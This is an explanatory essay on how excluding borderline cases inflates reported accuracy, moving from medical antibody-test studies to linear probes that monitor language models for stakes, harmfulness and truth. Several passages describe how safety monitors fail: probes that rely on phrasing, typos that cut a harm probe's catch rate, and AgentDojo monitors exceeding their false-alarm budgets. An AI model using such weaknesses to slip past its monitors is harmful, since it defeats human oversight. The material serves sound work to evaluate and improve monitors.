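The YHLO test missed about 15% of positives in the full sample and 4% in the reduced one. Its false positive rate fell only from 0.6% to 0.5%, and the other three tests' false positive rates changed equally little. This is probably because most people in the study had never been infected and were far from the cut-off, so the filter removed few borderline negatives. Filtering can therefore lower one error rate more than the other, with the larger effect on the class that has more of its members near the boundary.

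Removal also changed which test ranked first. Roche S led by more than three points on all samples, but Roche N led by half a point once the middle samples were removed. That small lead is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude only that the reduced sample no longer distinguished the two tests. In the simple model above, a better probe stays ahead whatever a study removes. Real detectors can have different strengths, though, and a test set without borderline cases won't show that a detector handles them well. A similar question arises for scores that estimate a language model's uncertainty. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) audits 35 such scores on 11,019 released results, without excluding any rows.

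The reduced sample gave figures close to those the manufacturers had published. Einhauser and colleagues think early manufacturers mostly had access to blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and to samples from before the pandemic. The tests licensed earliest gained the most from removal, which fits that explanation.

### How much weight the medical average can bear

One experiment on four antibody tests is weak evidence about tests in general. *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) looked for a typical effect across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. It examined whether studies with a given design feature reported higher accuracy than other studies of the same test.

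Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. If a test is positive for 80% of the sick and negative for 80% of the healthy, the odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16. A test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. The relative diagnostic odds ratio compares two study designs by dividing the first design's ratio by the second's. A value above 1 means the first design makes the test look more accurate.

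Studies that compared severe cases with healthy people had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9, the largest for any study design feature. A factor of 4.9 would raise the diagnostic odds ratio of the test in the example from 16 to about 78, as if the test were right about roughly 90% of each group instead of 80%. The simple model gives effects of a similar size. For the probe with ρ = 0.6 and a threshold at the midpoint, keeping only cases beyond one standard deviation multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by nearly seven, and removing the middle third roughly doubles it.

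But the estimate of 4.9 is very weak. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes both no inflation and a large one. At the bottom of that range, the test in the example would appear to be right about 76% of the time, slightly less than its true accuracy. At the top, it would appear to be right about 96% of the time. Only five studies, from two meta-analyses, had compared severe cases with healthy people, and the two meta-analyses disagreed. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The *Spectrum bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, an online reference for medical researchers, repeats the 4.9 and cites other evidence in the same direction. For example, in a review of 151 studies of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis, designs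 that chose patients and healthy controls separately overestimated sensitivity.

In the same analysis, 85 studies had excluded patients with features likely to produce a wrong test result, yet their reported accuracy was not clearly higher. Their relative ratio was 0.9, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.3, and this estimate rests on far more data than the 4.9. The result is consistent with the model, because a patient likely to get a wrong test result, for instance because of a second illness, need not have a borderline case of the disease. Excluding a few such patients also changes a sample much less than taking only the two ends. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every exclusion rule has a large effect.

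Rutjes and colleagues also describe how selection can lower measured accuracy. When confirming a diagnosis is expensive or invasive, doctors may skip it for patients whose condition is obvious. A study of confirmed diagnoses then lacks clear cases, and the test looks worse than it is. McKenzie and colleagues did something roughly similar in probe research when they filtered out messages with giveaway words such as "crisis". Removing easy examples lowers the AUROC and removing ambiguous ones raises it, so a dataset that has gone through both filters could have a higher or lower AUROC than the full population.

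Although its average size is in doubt, the effect can matter a great deal in a single case. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. A study of hospital patients with the infection and unrelated controls reports that the test is right 97% of the time in both groups. A study in the general population reports that it is right for 72% of infected people and 92% of the rest. If one in ten of the doctor's patients is infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study and a 50% chance by the second. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a review of cancer tests, treats a high AUROC from advanced cancers and healthy volunteers as a development estimate, unless the study recruited the kind of people who would actually take the test.

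### What if the labels in the middle are noise?

The model gave every middle case a correct label. Researchers who drop such cases usually reply that these cases have no correct label, or that nobody can find it reliably, so keeping them would only add noise. This is a good argument, and for some cases it is clearly right.

Suppose a probe that makes no mistakes scores four high-stakes conversations at 9 and four low-stakes ones at 1, for an AUROC of 1. Now suppose the test set also includes four messages as unclear as "Should I take it?" The probe gives each a 5, which is the best it can do. The study has only two classes, so someone labels each message by flipping a coin, and two come out high-stakes and two low-stakes.

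The test set now has six positives and six negatives, which make 36 pairs. The probe still ranks the 16 pairs of clear cases correctly, as well as the 16 mixed pairs, since 9 is higher than 5 and 5 is higher than 1. The remaining four pairs match one ambiguous message against another. Their scores are tied, so each pair counts as half. The total is 34 out of 36, and the AUROC has fallen to 0.94 even though the probe puts no pair in the wrong order. In general, if a share m of each class consists of such messages, a perfect probe scores 1 − m²/2, which is 0.88 when half of the test set is ambiguous.

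Here the filtered figure of 1 is accurate and the unfiltered figure is too low. Dropping the middle cases therefore inflates the figure only when the claim is about a population in which those cases have a correct answer. "Should I take it?" has no correct answer without more context. But the phone contract has moderate stakes, so if the company decides that its alarm should start there, the contract is a positive and a probe that misses it has made an error.

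Both problems often occur together, because a middle case has a correct answer but an unreliable label. As an extreme example, suppose a coin flip replaces every label in the middle third for the model's probe with ρ = 0.6, whose true AUROC is 0.78. Keeping those cases gives 0.75, which is 0.03 too low, while dropping them gives 0.86, which is 0.08 too high. Dropping the middle cases can therefore distort the result more than keeping them, even when their labels are worthless. For a better probe, with ρ = 0.9 and a true AUROC of 0.94, keeping them gives about 0.89 and dropping them gives about 0.99, so the two errors are equally large.

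Psychologists have made the noise argument too, and Preacher and colleagues tried to test its premise. They modelled a 15-item questionnaire and calculated its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the population and 0.35 in each outer quarter, so the middle scores were more reliable. They expect the same pattern in most questionnaires, because most items suit people who are average on the trait.

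That doesn't fully answer the defence of clean labels. A judge may be off by one point anywhere on the scale, but turning a 5 into a 6 can move the example into the other class, while turning a 9 into an 8 doesn't change its label. Usher-Smith and colleagues make the same point about patients close to a diagnostic threshold. A middle score can therefore be good even when the two-class label made from it is poor. This is a stronger argument for comparing the probe with the judge's score directly than for deleting the example. Preacher and colleagues likewise advise against turning scores into two groups.

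Noise also remains after the middle is deleted, because the judge's errors affect which examples are removed. In another simulation, Preacher and colleagues measured 1,000 cases twice, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of scores, and dropped the middle third each time. About 81% of the cases that were extreme the first time were extreme the second time, and 37% of those in the middle had moved to an end. A judge that consistent would still discard a noticeably different set of "ambiguous" conversations on a second run.

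### No direct measurement for alignment probes

A researcher could easily repeat the antibody-test experiment with a probe by scoring it on a collection of conversations, removing the middle cases and scoring it again. A search of recent preprints found no study that does this for a probe of stakes, deception, truth or harmfulness, so any estimate of the effect's size for these probes is an inference from arithmetic and from other fields.

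McKenzie and colleagues mention that their high-stakes probe did worse on datasets where people agreed less about the labels, but this hint is hard to interpret. The probe may rank borderline cases badly, or it may be a good probe tested against noisy labels. The datasets also differ in topic, length and style, any of which could lower the score.

In this model, the AUROC for the full population depends heavily on how many cases the filter removed. Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.92 on clear cases, and the dropped cases did have correct answers. The AUROC for the full population is 0.92 if the filter removed nothing, about 0.84 if it removed the middle third, and about 0.76 if it kept only the cases beyond one standard deviation. Readers can't tell which of these applies unless they know how many cases were removed.

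## What removal does to the fitted direction and the alarm threshold

Removing borderline cases from the training set can change the probe, but removing them from the test set does not. Training without them may not harm the direction w, but the right alarm threshold, which depends on the constant b, often lies among the missing cases.

### When leaving out the middle does no harm

Suppose that the average activation moves in a straight line as stakes rise:

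E[h | t] = m + tv

Here E[h | t] is the average activation of all conversations with stakes t, m is that average at t = 0, and v is the direction in which the average moves. Take any group of high-stakes conversations whose stakes average T₁, and any low-stakes group whose stakes average T₀. The difference of means is

(m + T₁v) − (m + T₀v) = (T₁ − T₀)v

Dropping the middle examples changes T₁ and T₀, so it changes the length of the fitted vector but not its direction. In the earlier toy example, the vector was (3, −1). Suppose the two groups had average stakes of 1 and −1. Keeping only extreme cases, with average stakes of 2 and −2, would double the vector to (6, −2), which ranks every conversation in the same order.

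The argument holds only if the exclusion rule depends on the stakes alone. Logistic regression gives less weight to activation numbers that vary a lot for reasons other than the stakes. With plenty of data, its direction also stays the same after removal, provided that this other variation follows a bell curve and is equally large at every level of stakes. Some other methods fail even in an ideal case. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers pairs of examples whose activations all differ by exactly the same vector. Subtracting the averages recovers that vector. A common alternative uses the direction along which the differences vary most, and it fails here because the differences don't vary.

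Training on only the clear cases can also be efficient. Suppose a researcher has scored 1,000 conversations whose stakes follow a bell curve, and wants to estimate v. The simplest method is to split them at the midpoint and subtract the averages. Dropping the middle third first makes this estimate as precise as a midpoint split of about 1,250 conversations, because the greater distance between the remaining cases more than makes up for the smaller sample. But keeping all 1,000 and fitting a line between each activation number and the graded score is as precise as a midpoint split of about 1,570. Deletion therefore reduces power, as Preacher warns, compared with an analysis that uses the grades, but not compared with one that splits them into two classes.

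### When the activations follow a curve

The straight line is an assumption that clear cases alone can't test. Suppose low-stakes conversations have an average activation of (0, 0), moderate ones (3, 0) and high-stakes ones (3, 4), so the three averages don't lie on a straight line. The difference of means between high and low stakes gives the direction (3, 4), on which the three averages score 0, 9 and 25. The midpoint between the low and high scores is 12.5, so the phone contract from the earlier examples, a moderate case, falls on the low-stakes side.

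A company that wants an alarm for moderate stakes could lower the threshold to 5, but the probe would still rank cases less accurately than it could. Only the first number helps distinguish low stakes from moderate, and this probe gives more weight to the second, which adds only noise to that distinction. The best direction for separating low from moderate stakes is (3, 0), 53 degrees from the fitted one. The fitted probe may still look perfect on the clear cases.

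*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that activations often traced a curve when models were given sentences that differed mainly in one graded quantity, such as temperature. This may not hold for harmfulness, and a gentle curve would do little damage. A researcher could check with the method of *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), which averages the activations for each value of an ordered quantity and counts how many directions account for 90% of the variation among those averages. If one direction is enough, the averages lie close to a line, though the paper warns that the individual activations may still form separate clumps. For stakes, the method would need ten averages, one for each judge score, but a dataset filtered like that of McKenzie and colleagues has no examples for scores 4 to 7.

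Drawing a smooth curve across the gap doesn't replace the missing data. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) discusses this problem for days of the week, where one can fit a curve through the average activations of the seven days even though the points between two days may correspond to nothing the model represents. The paper calls for evidence that such activations occur naturally and that they affect the model's behaviour as an intermediate value should. If intermediate activations meet this test but lie along a curve, one direction may not be enough. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fits a separate set of weights for each of several points along a scale and gets its steering directions from the differences between them.

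### When the clear cases also differ in wording

Let z be 1 if a request uses a certain phrasing, such as "How to", and 0 if it doesn't, and let k be the effect of that phrasing on the activation. If Z₁ and Z₀ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that use it, the difference of means becomes

(T₁ − T₀)v + (Z₁ − Z₀)k

A difference in phrasing between the two classes tilts the fitted direction towards phrasing. Dropping ambiguous examples widens the gap between the classes in the property being probed, which helps, but it may also widen the gap in phrasing. The outcome depends on which gap grows faster. When researchers take the two classes from unrelated sources, the phrasing can differ almost completely.

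Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same sources as the training data. When trained on one harmful collection and tested on two others, they detected only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy on the two collections tested rose again to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied largely on phrasing. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original sources, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

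*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests Latent Guard, a monitor that checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. On reworded requests, a word-based classifier ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard did in all 15 models.

Both experiments show what a direction can pick up when the two classes differ widely. Neither removes the middle examples from a graded dataset, so neither isolates the effect of an exclusion rule. Adding borderline requests would help only if those requests broke the correlation between wording and harm.

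### A threshold that the data don't fix

Even a perfect direction needs an alarm threshold. Suppose that every clear low-stakes conversation scores below −1 and every clear high-stakes one scores above +1. Thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5 then both make no errors on the retained data. But real traffic also contains conversations that score between −1 and +1, such as one about a phone contract that scores 0.2, which only the first threshold would flag. If scores in real traffic follow a standard normal distribution, the first threshold flags 69% of conversations and the second flags 31%.

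The training method still sets a threshold. A difference-of-means probe often uses the midpoint between the two averages, and a support vector machine, another linear classifier, puts its boundary in the middle of the gap between the classes. Logistic regression sets a threshold that depends partly on how many examples each class has. None of these choices depends on how much risk the company wants to tolerate.

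Setting the threshold by its false positive rate doesn't solve the problem if the negatives are all clear ones. Suppose the probe's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the stakes in the bell-curve model, and the threshold flags 5% of the retained low-stakes conversations. The same threshold flags 8% of all low-stakes conversations if the study dropped the middle third, and 14% if the study kept only cases beyond one standard deviation.

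A larger sample of clear negatives wouldn't change these figures. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a company needs at least 59 independent negatives to be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of negatives, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 1%, it needs 299. But the calculation assumes that those negatives come from the same distribution as the ones the monitor will encounter in use, and a filtered sample doesn't. Such a limit can also fail without any filter for middle cases. The paper reports that on AgentDojo, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in the material they read, two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms reached 18.7% and 20.0%.

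Such failures barely show in AUROC. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message given to a probe for malicious requests. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious requests it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97% to 85%.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz tested both the direction and the threshold. For each of five models, he fitted a difference-of-means direction to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. He used another 100 from each source to choose the layer and to set the threshold so that 95% of those harmful requests scored above it. He then applied the direction, layer and threshold to new data without changing them.

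Schwarz's new data were 450 pairs of requests, in sets of 70, 120, 217 and 43. Each pair matches a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use and analysing such a program during an authorised response to an attack. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every one by hand. The broad test, used for comparison, combined 320 further AdvBench requests with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Those safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain alarming words but ask for nothing harmful.

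The results for the main set of 70 pairs were as follows.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
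| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The probes caught nearly everything harmful, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests. For Llama and Mistral 7B, the alarm hardly distinguished between the two classes. AUROC also fell by 0.165 to 0.344 on the other three sets.

The threshold causes part of the failure. The average of the two error rates, missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones, was between 37% and 50%, and flagging every request would give 50%. When Schwarz kept the directions but chose new thresholds on some of the matched pairs, the average error on the rest was between 23% and 33%. That is still far too high for a safety filter, so the directions are also part of the problem. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but a harmless request about one topic often outscored a harmful request about another,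 and no single threshold can classify both correctly when that happens.

Other classifiers trained on the same activations failed in the opposite way. Schwarz tried logistic regression and two nonlinear methods, with thresholds set by the same rule. These classifiers blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests in the main set but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. On AdvBench, all of these probes had caught more than 92% of harmful requests. The broad training data therefore allowed very different decisions about borderline requests, and the fitting method determined, more or less by accident, which decisions a probe made.

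### How far the Schwarz result applies to ambiguous cases

Schwarz's pairs are hard cases more than ambiguous ones, since the automated judge in his audit agreed with 94% of his labels. The study therefore shows what happens when the training data lack legitimate requests about dangerous topics. Leaving out requests that nobody can classify might do less damage. But a filter can remove both kinds of request. If a judge rates an authorised malware analysis 5 out of 10 for harmfulness, the score cutoff removes it along with the unclear cases.

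Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, but they would have flagged many more if they simply reacted to alarming words. Wang and colleagues found false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same kind of prompt. The two studies used different layers and word positions and set their thresholds differently, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Schwarz's probes scored the harmless half of the matched pairs far higher than the XSTest prompts, so testing only on XSTest would have missed the problem of false alarms. This difference in scores suggests that the probes react to dangerous subject matter more than to single words.

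Two classifiers that used only the text, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests as the probes, also lost most of their performance. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567, lower than any of the probes. The training data seem to be a large part of the problem, though the probes learned more from them than the text classifiers did.

Better labels removed most of the error, which is the strongest evidence that the training data was at fault. Schwarz trained new probes for three of the models on matched pairs and tested them on pairs they hadn't seen. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached an AUROC of at least 0.930 on the sets of 120 and 217. The activations therefore already contained the distinction. Some of the gain may come from quirks of the synthetic pairs, because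 text classifiers trained on matched pairs also reached an AUROC between 0.908 and 0.955 on the main set.

The probes also improved without training on the exact kind of pair used in the test. Schwarz fitted directions to a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, using methods that allow for how activations vary within a class. With thresholds from that collection, the probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. The data, method and prompt format all changed at once, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

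Hard examples in the training data don't guarantee a usable threshold. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another collection. At the probes' default threshold, 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts triggered false alarms.

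### Training with the middle kept

Instead of deleting a 5 out of 10, a researcher can train on it. One way is regression, which fits the judge's score y directly by minimising

Σ(y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first part adds up the squared errors over all examples. The second penalizes large weights, with strength λ, which stops the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. The phone contract then pulls the probe's output towards 5. Because the output is on the judge's scale, a company can discuss whether its alarm should start at 4 or at 7. It still has to check the threshold on real traffic, since a noisy probe's predictions cluster around the average. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.6, a conversation two standard deviations above average gets a prediction that is, on average, 0.72 standard deviations above average. Regression also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal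 to the step from 8 to 9, which may not match how the judge uses the scale.

The other way keeps logistic regression but allows labels between 0 and 1. The probe turns its score into a probability p, and the loss for one example is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With ordinary labels, y is 1 or 0, so one of the two loss terms is zero. If two of five raters call the phone contract high-stakes, y is 0.4. The loss is then 1.42 if the probe outputs 0.9, 0.98 if it outputs 0.1, and lowest, at 0.67, if it outputs 0.4. Each training step moves the score in proportion to y − p, so the example pulls p down when it is above 0.4 and up when it is below. This has the same effect as including five copies of the message in the dataset, two labelled high-stakes and three low-stakes. With a majority vote, the label would be 0 and training would keep pushing p towards zero.

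*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer labels that preserve the uncertainty. When the true probabilities are known, a model fitted to labels drawn at random from them gives correct probabilities, while one fitted to each example's more likely label doesn't. This applies when y is a probability or a share of raters. When y is a rescaled judge score, p measures degree, so an output of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance. A statement about an invented city needs a third class instead of a fractional label, because it isn't half true.

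Binary labels are still common. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains its probes, which screen conversations for harmful content, on exchanges labelled either 1 or 0. A search of recent preprints found no study that trains a probe for stakes or harmfulness both ways and compares the results on borderline cases. Two studies make similar comparisons for other properties.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic probe to predict how much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers, grouped those that meant the same, and calculated a number that is zero if all ten agree and grows as they spread out. They split this number into high and low at the best-fitting cut, without dropping the middle. They also tried fractional labels that rose smoothly around the cut, and mention that early results showed no improvement.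 They give no figures, and their aim was to predict whether an answer was right or wrong, so a gain confined to the middle could easily have gone unnoticed.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict a model's success on maths problems before it starts to answer. For graded training they used the share of correct answers, out of 50 attempts for the smaller models and 5 for the largest. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the true shares. Probes trained on a single right-or-wrong outcome reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85 on maths, and the researchers conclude that the binary outcome is easier to predict. But the two measures aren't on the same scale, and the problems differed too. In the bell-curve model, rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.64 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.81, well within the binary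 probes' range. The conversion is rough, since success rates don't follow a bell curve, but it removes most of the binary probes' apparent advantage. The researchers also trained regression probes on how difficult students had found each problem, and these reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. So a linear probe can follow some graded properties closely when its training data include the middle of the range.

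The clearest comparison on borderline cases comes from outside language models. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) trained an image network to identify the script of manuscript pages, once with a single label per page and once with graded labels that reflected the experts' spread of opinion. The graded labels didn't significantly change overall accuracy, but they moved the network's probabilities closer to the experts' opinions. The improvement was largest on transitional pages, where the distance from the experts fell from 0.386 to about 0.27 (0 is a perfect match). Blurring the labels without using the experts' opinions didn't produce this improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the graded labels, because training on them minimised a similar distance. With graded labels, the network's top answer on transitional pages was also right less often, 25% of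 the time instead of 44%. That difference could be due to chance, but it was about the same size in two repeat runs.

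## Truth probes and statements that are neither true nor false

A statement about an invented city, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", is neither true nor false, so it needs a third class rather than a graded label. Most research on how models represent truth leaves out such statements, so it can't show how a truth probe would classify them.

### How researchers build a truth probe

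A truth probe is trained on short factual statements known to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses logistic regression instead. It takes the activation at the last word of a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", subtracts the average activation, and fits a probe with no constant term. A statement counts as true if its score is above zero and false if it is below.

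These probes depend less on wording than the harmfulness probes that Wang and colleagues tested. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers trained only on the wording of statements were close to chance on most truth datasets. When trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier was right 49% of the time, while Marks and Tegmark's probes for two models were right 97% of the time.

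A probe may still track something that only correlates with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives the example of whether a statement is commonly believed. Common belief matches the truth about the location of Paris but not in the case of a popular misconception.

A two-class probe gives every activation a score, including the activation for the Staakess statement. It classifies the statement as true or false unless the score is exactly zero.

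### Halfway between true and false, or somewhere else

One hypothesis is that statements that are neither true nor false have activations halfway between those of false and true statements. Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, and that true statements average (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0). The truth probe uses only the first number. If statements about invented cities average (0, 0), they score near zero, and researchers can identify them by treating a band of scores around zero as "neither".

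The other hypothesis is that these statements lie in their own region, for instance around (1.5, 3). The truth probe would then score them 1.5 and classify them as true. Widening the band to include 1.5 would also capture many true statements. But a separate probe that uses the second number would easily identify the statements that are neither true nor false, if the training data included them.

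Both hypotheses could be true at once. Statements around (0, 3), for example, would be halfway along the truth direction and also differ from true and false statements in another way. A band around zero tests where the statements fall on the truth direction, and a probe trained on a third class tests whether anything else sets them apart.

### Three datasets with invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran both kinds of test on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built three datasets, in which roughly half the statements contain "not".

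| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The researchers invented 500 city names using a program that learns which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names. They removed the names that appeared in a geographical database, then those for which a web search found a real city whose name differed by only one or two letters. This left 219 names.

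The study compared six methods. The simplest was to ask the model in a multiple-choice prompt. Three were two-class probes trained on true and false statements. One used the difference of means, another used separate directions for truth and for whether the statement contains "not", and the third first compressed the activations into a few directions. The fifth method was a three-class support vector machine (SVM), also trained on "neither" statements. All four probes learned from the last word position.

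The sixth method, sAwMIL, combines three probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two. The probes use every word position, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" depends on its last word. Training first fits a rough boundary to whole statements, assuming only that a positive statement has the signal in at least one position. It then keeps as positive examples only the highest-scoring positions in the deciding part of the statement, here "Latvia", and fits an ordinary SVM to the result. Finally, the method rescales the three scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1.

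### Turning scores into sets of labels

Conformal prediction converts these probabilities into a set of possible labels. It needs calibration statements, which have known labels and play no part in training the probe. For each one, it calculates how badly the correct label fits the probe's output:

misfit = (1 − (probability of the label − highest probability of any other label)) / 2

The misfit is 0 if the probe gives the label a probability of 1, and 1 if it gives all the probability to another label. For a new statement, the method calculates the misfit of each possible label and compares it with the n calibration statements:

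ψ = (1 + number of calibration statements with at least this misfit) / (n + 1)

A label is included in the set if its ψ is above 0.1. Suppose the probe gives a new statement a probability of 0.7 for "true", 0.2 for "neither" and 0.1 for "false". The misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. If 39 of 99 calibration statements have a misfit of at least 0.25, then ψ for "true" is 40/100 = 0.4, and "true" is included. If only four have a misfit of at least 0.75, then ψ for "neither" is 5/100 = 0.05, so "neither" and "false" are excluded and the set contains only "true". sAwMIL abstains when a set contains several labels or none.

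The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration statements. The correct label's misfit is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration misfits, so it falls in the worst tenth at most 10% of the time. The 90% figure is an average over all statements, and the set may contain the correct label less often for a single class.

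Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added conformal prediction to the three two-class probes, using only true and false statements for calibration. This method gives each statement a set of possible labels, and they classed a statement as "neither" if its set was empty or contained both labels. For these probes, a label fits better the further the score lies on its side of the boundary, so only statements that score within a band around the boundary can be classed as "neither". The method therefore directly tests the halfway hypothesis. Its 90% guarantee doesn't cover "neither" statements, because the calibration data contain none.

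### What the two-class probes did with them

The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance, averaged over the models with each probe at its best layer. The third row is calculated for comparison. It assumes a probe that classifies every true and false statement correctly but never returns "neither", and so splits the remaining statements evenly between true and false.

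| Method | City Locations | Medical Indications | Word Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Two-class probes with a "neither" band (range of three) | 0.67–0.72 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Perfect on true and false, never "neither" | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Three-class SVM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements counted | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The two-class probes barely beat the hypothetical probe on cities and did worse on the other two datasets, so the band helped little. These probes often classed "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. In one Llama model, most statements about invented cities fell outside the band. The difference-of-means probe also gave high-confidence true-or-false outputs at words such as "the" and "city", before there was any claim to classify.

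This is strong evidence that statements with invented names don't cluster tightly at the midpoint. Their average could still be at the midpoint with the statements widely scattered around it, because the width of the band depends only on the true and false statements. That average would be of little use for classifying a single statement.

Including "neither" statements in training made a large difference. When every statement is scored, the plain three-class SVM did slightly better than sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on, so most of the improvement seems to come from the third class rather than from sAwMIL's more elaborate training. But sAwMIL kept its accuracy when it had to search a whole sentence for the deciding word, while the SVM lost some.

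sAwMIL also works to some extent across topics. Its score ranged from 0.62, when trained on cities and tested on medicines, to 0.90, when trained on word definitions and tested on cities. The paper also gives higher transfer averages, of 0.82 to 0.88, but these leave out the statements on which sAwMIL abstained. Leaving them out can inflate a score in much the same way as dropping ambiguous examples from the test set.

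### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

If models encoded truth and falsehood along a single line, the direction for "true" would be the exact opposite of the direction for "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors covers. For two vectors, it is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are perpendicular and equally long. The effective rank was 1.73 for the SVM's two directions and 1.93 for sAwMIL's. They conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

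But a third class can produce this result even when true and false are exact opposites. In the two-number example, true statements average (2, 0), false ones (−2, 0) and "neither" statements (1.5, 3). The false and "neither" groups together average (−0.25, 1.5), so the difference-of-means direction for true against the rest is (2.25, −1.5). For false against the rest, it is (−3.75, −1.5). By the usual formula, the effective rank of these two directions is about 1.9, because both point away from the "neither" group. The measured 1.93 therefore fits a separate region for "neither", but it isn't good evidence of an asymmetry between true and false.

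*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) gives better evidence for more than one truth direction. It fitted a probe, then fitted a second one at right angles to the first, and the second still beat chance. The paper used only true and false answers, so this result does not show where statements that are neither true nor false would fall.

### Interventions on the truth direction

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions influence what a model writes. They took the part of a statement before the deciding word, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at its last position along the truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. They measured how each shift changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. The effect specific to truth is

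(correct, forwards − correct, backwards) − (random, forwards − random, backwards)

Suppose the correct ending changes by +0.5 and −0.3, and the random one by +0.1 and −0.1. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Subtracting the change in the random ending removes any shift that affects all words alike. The researchers divided each effect by the variation their statistical model left unexplained, took the absolute value, and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset.

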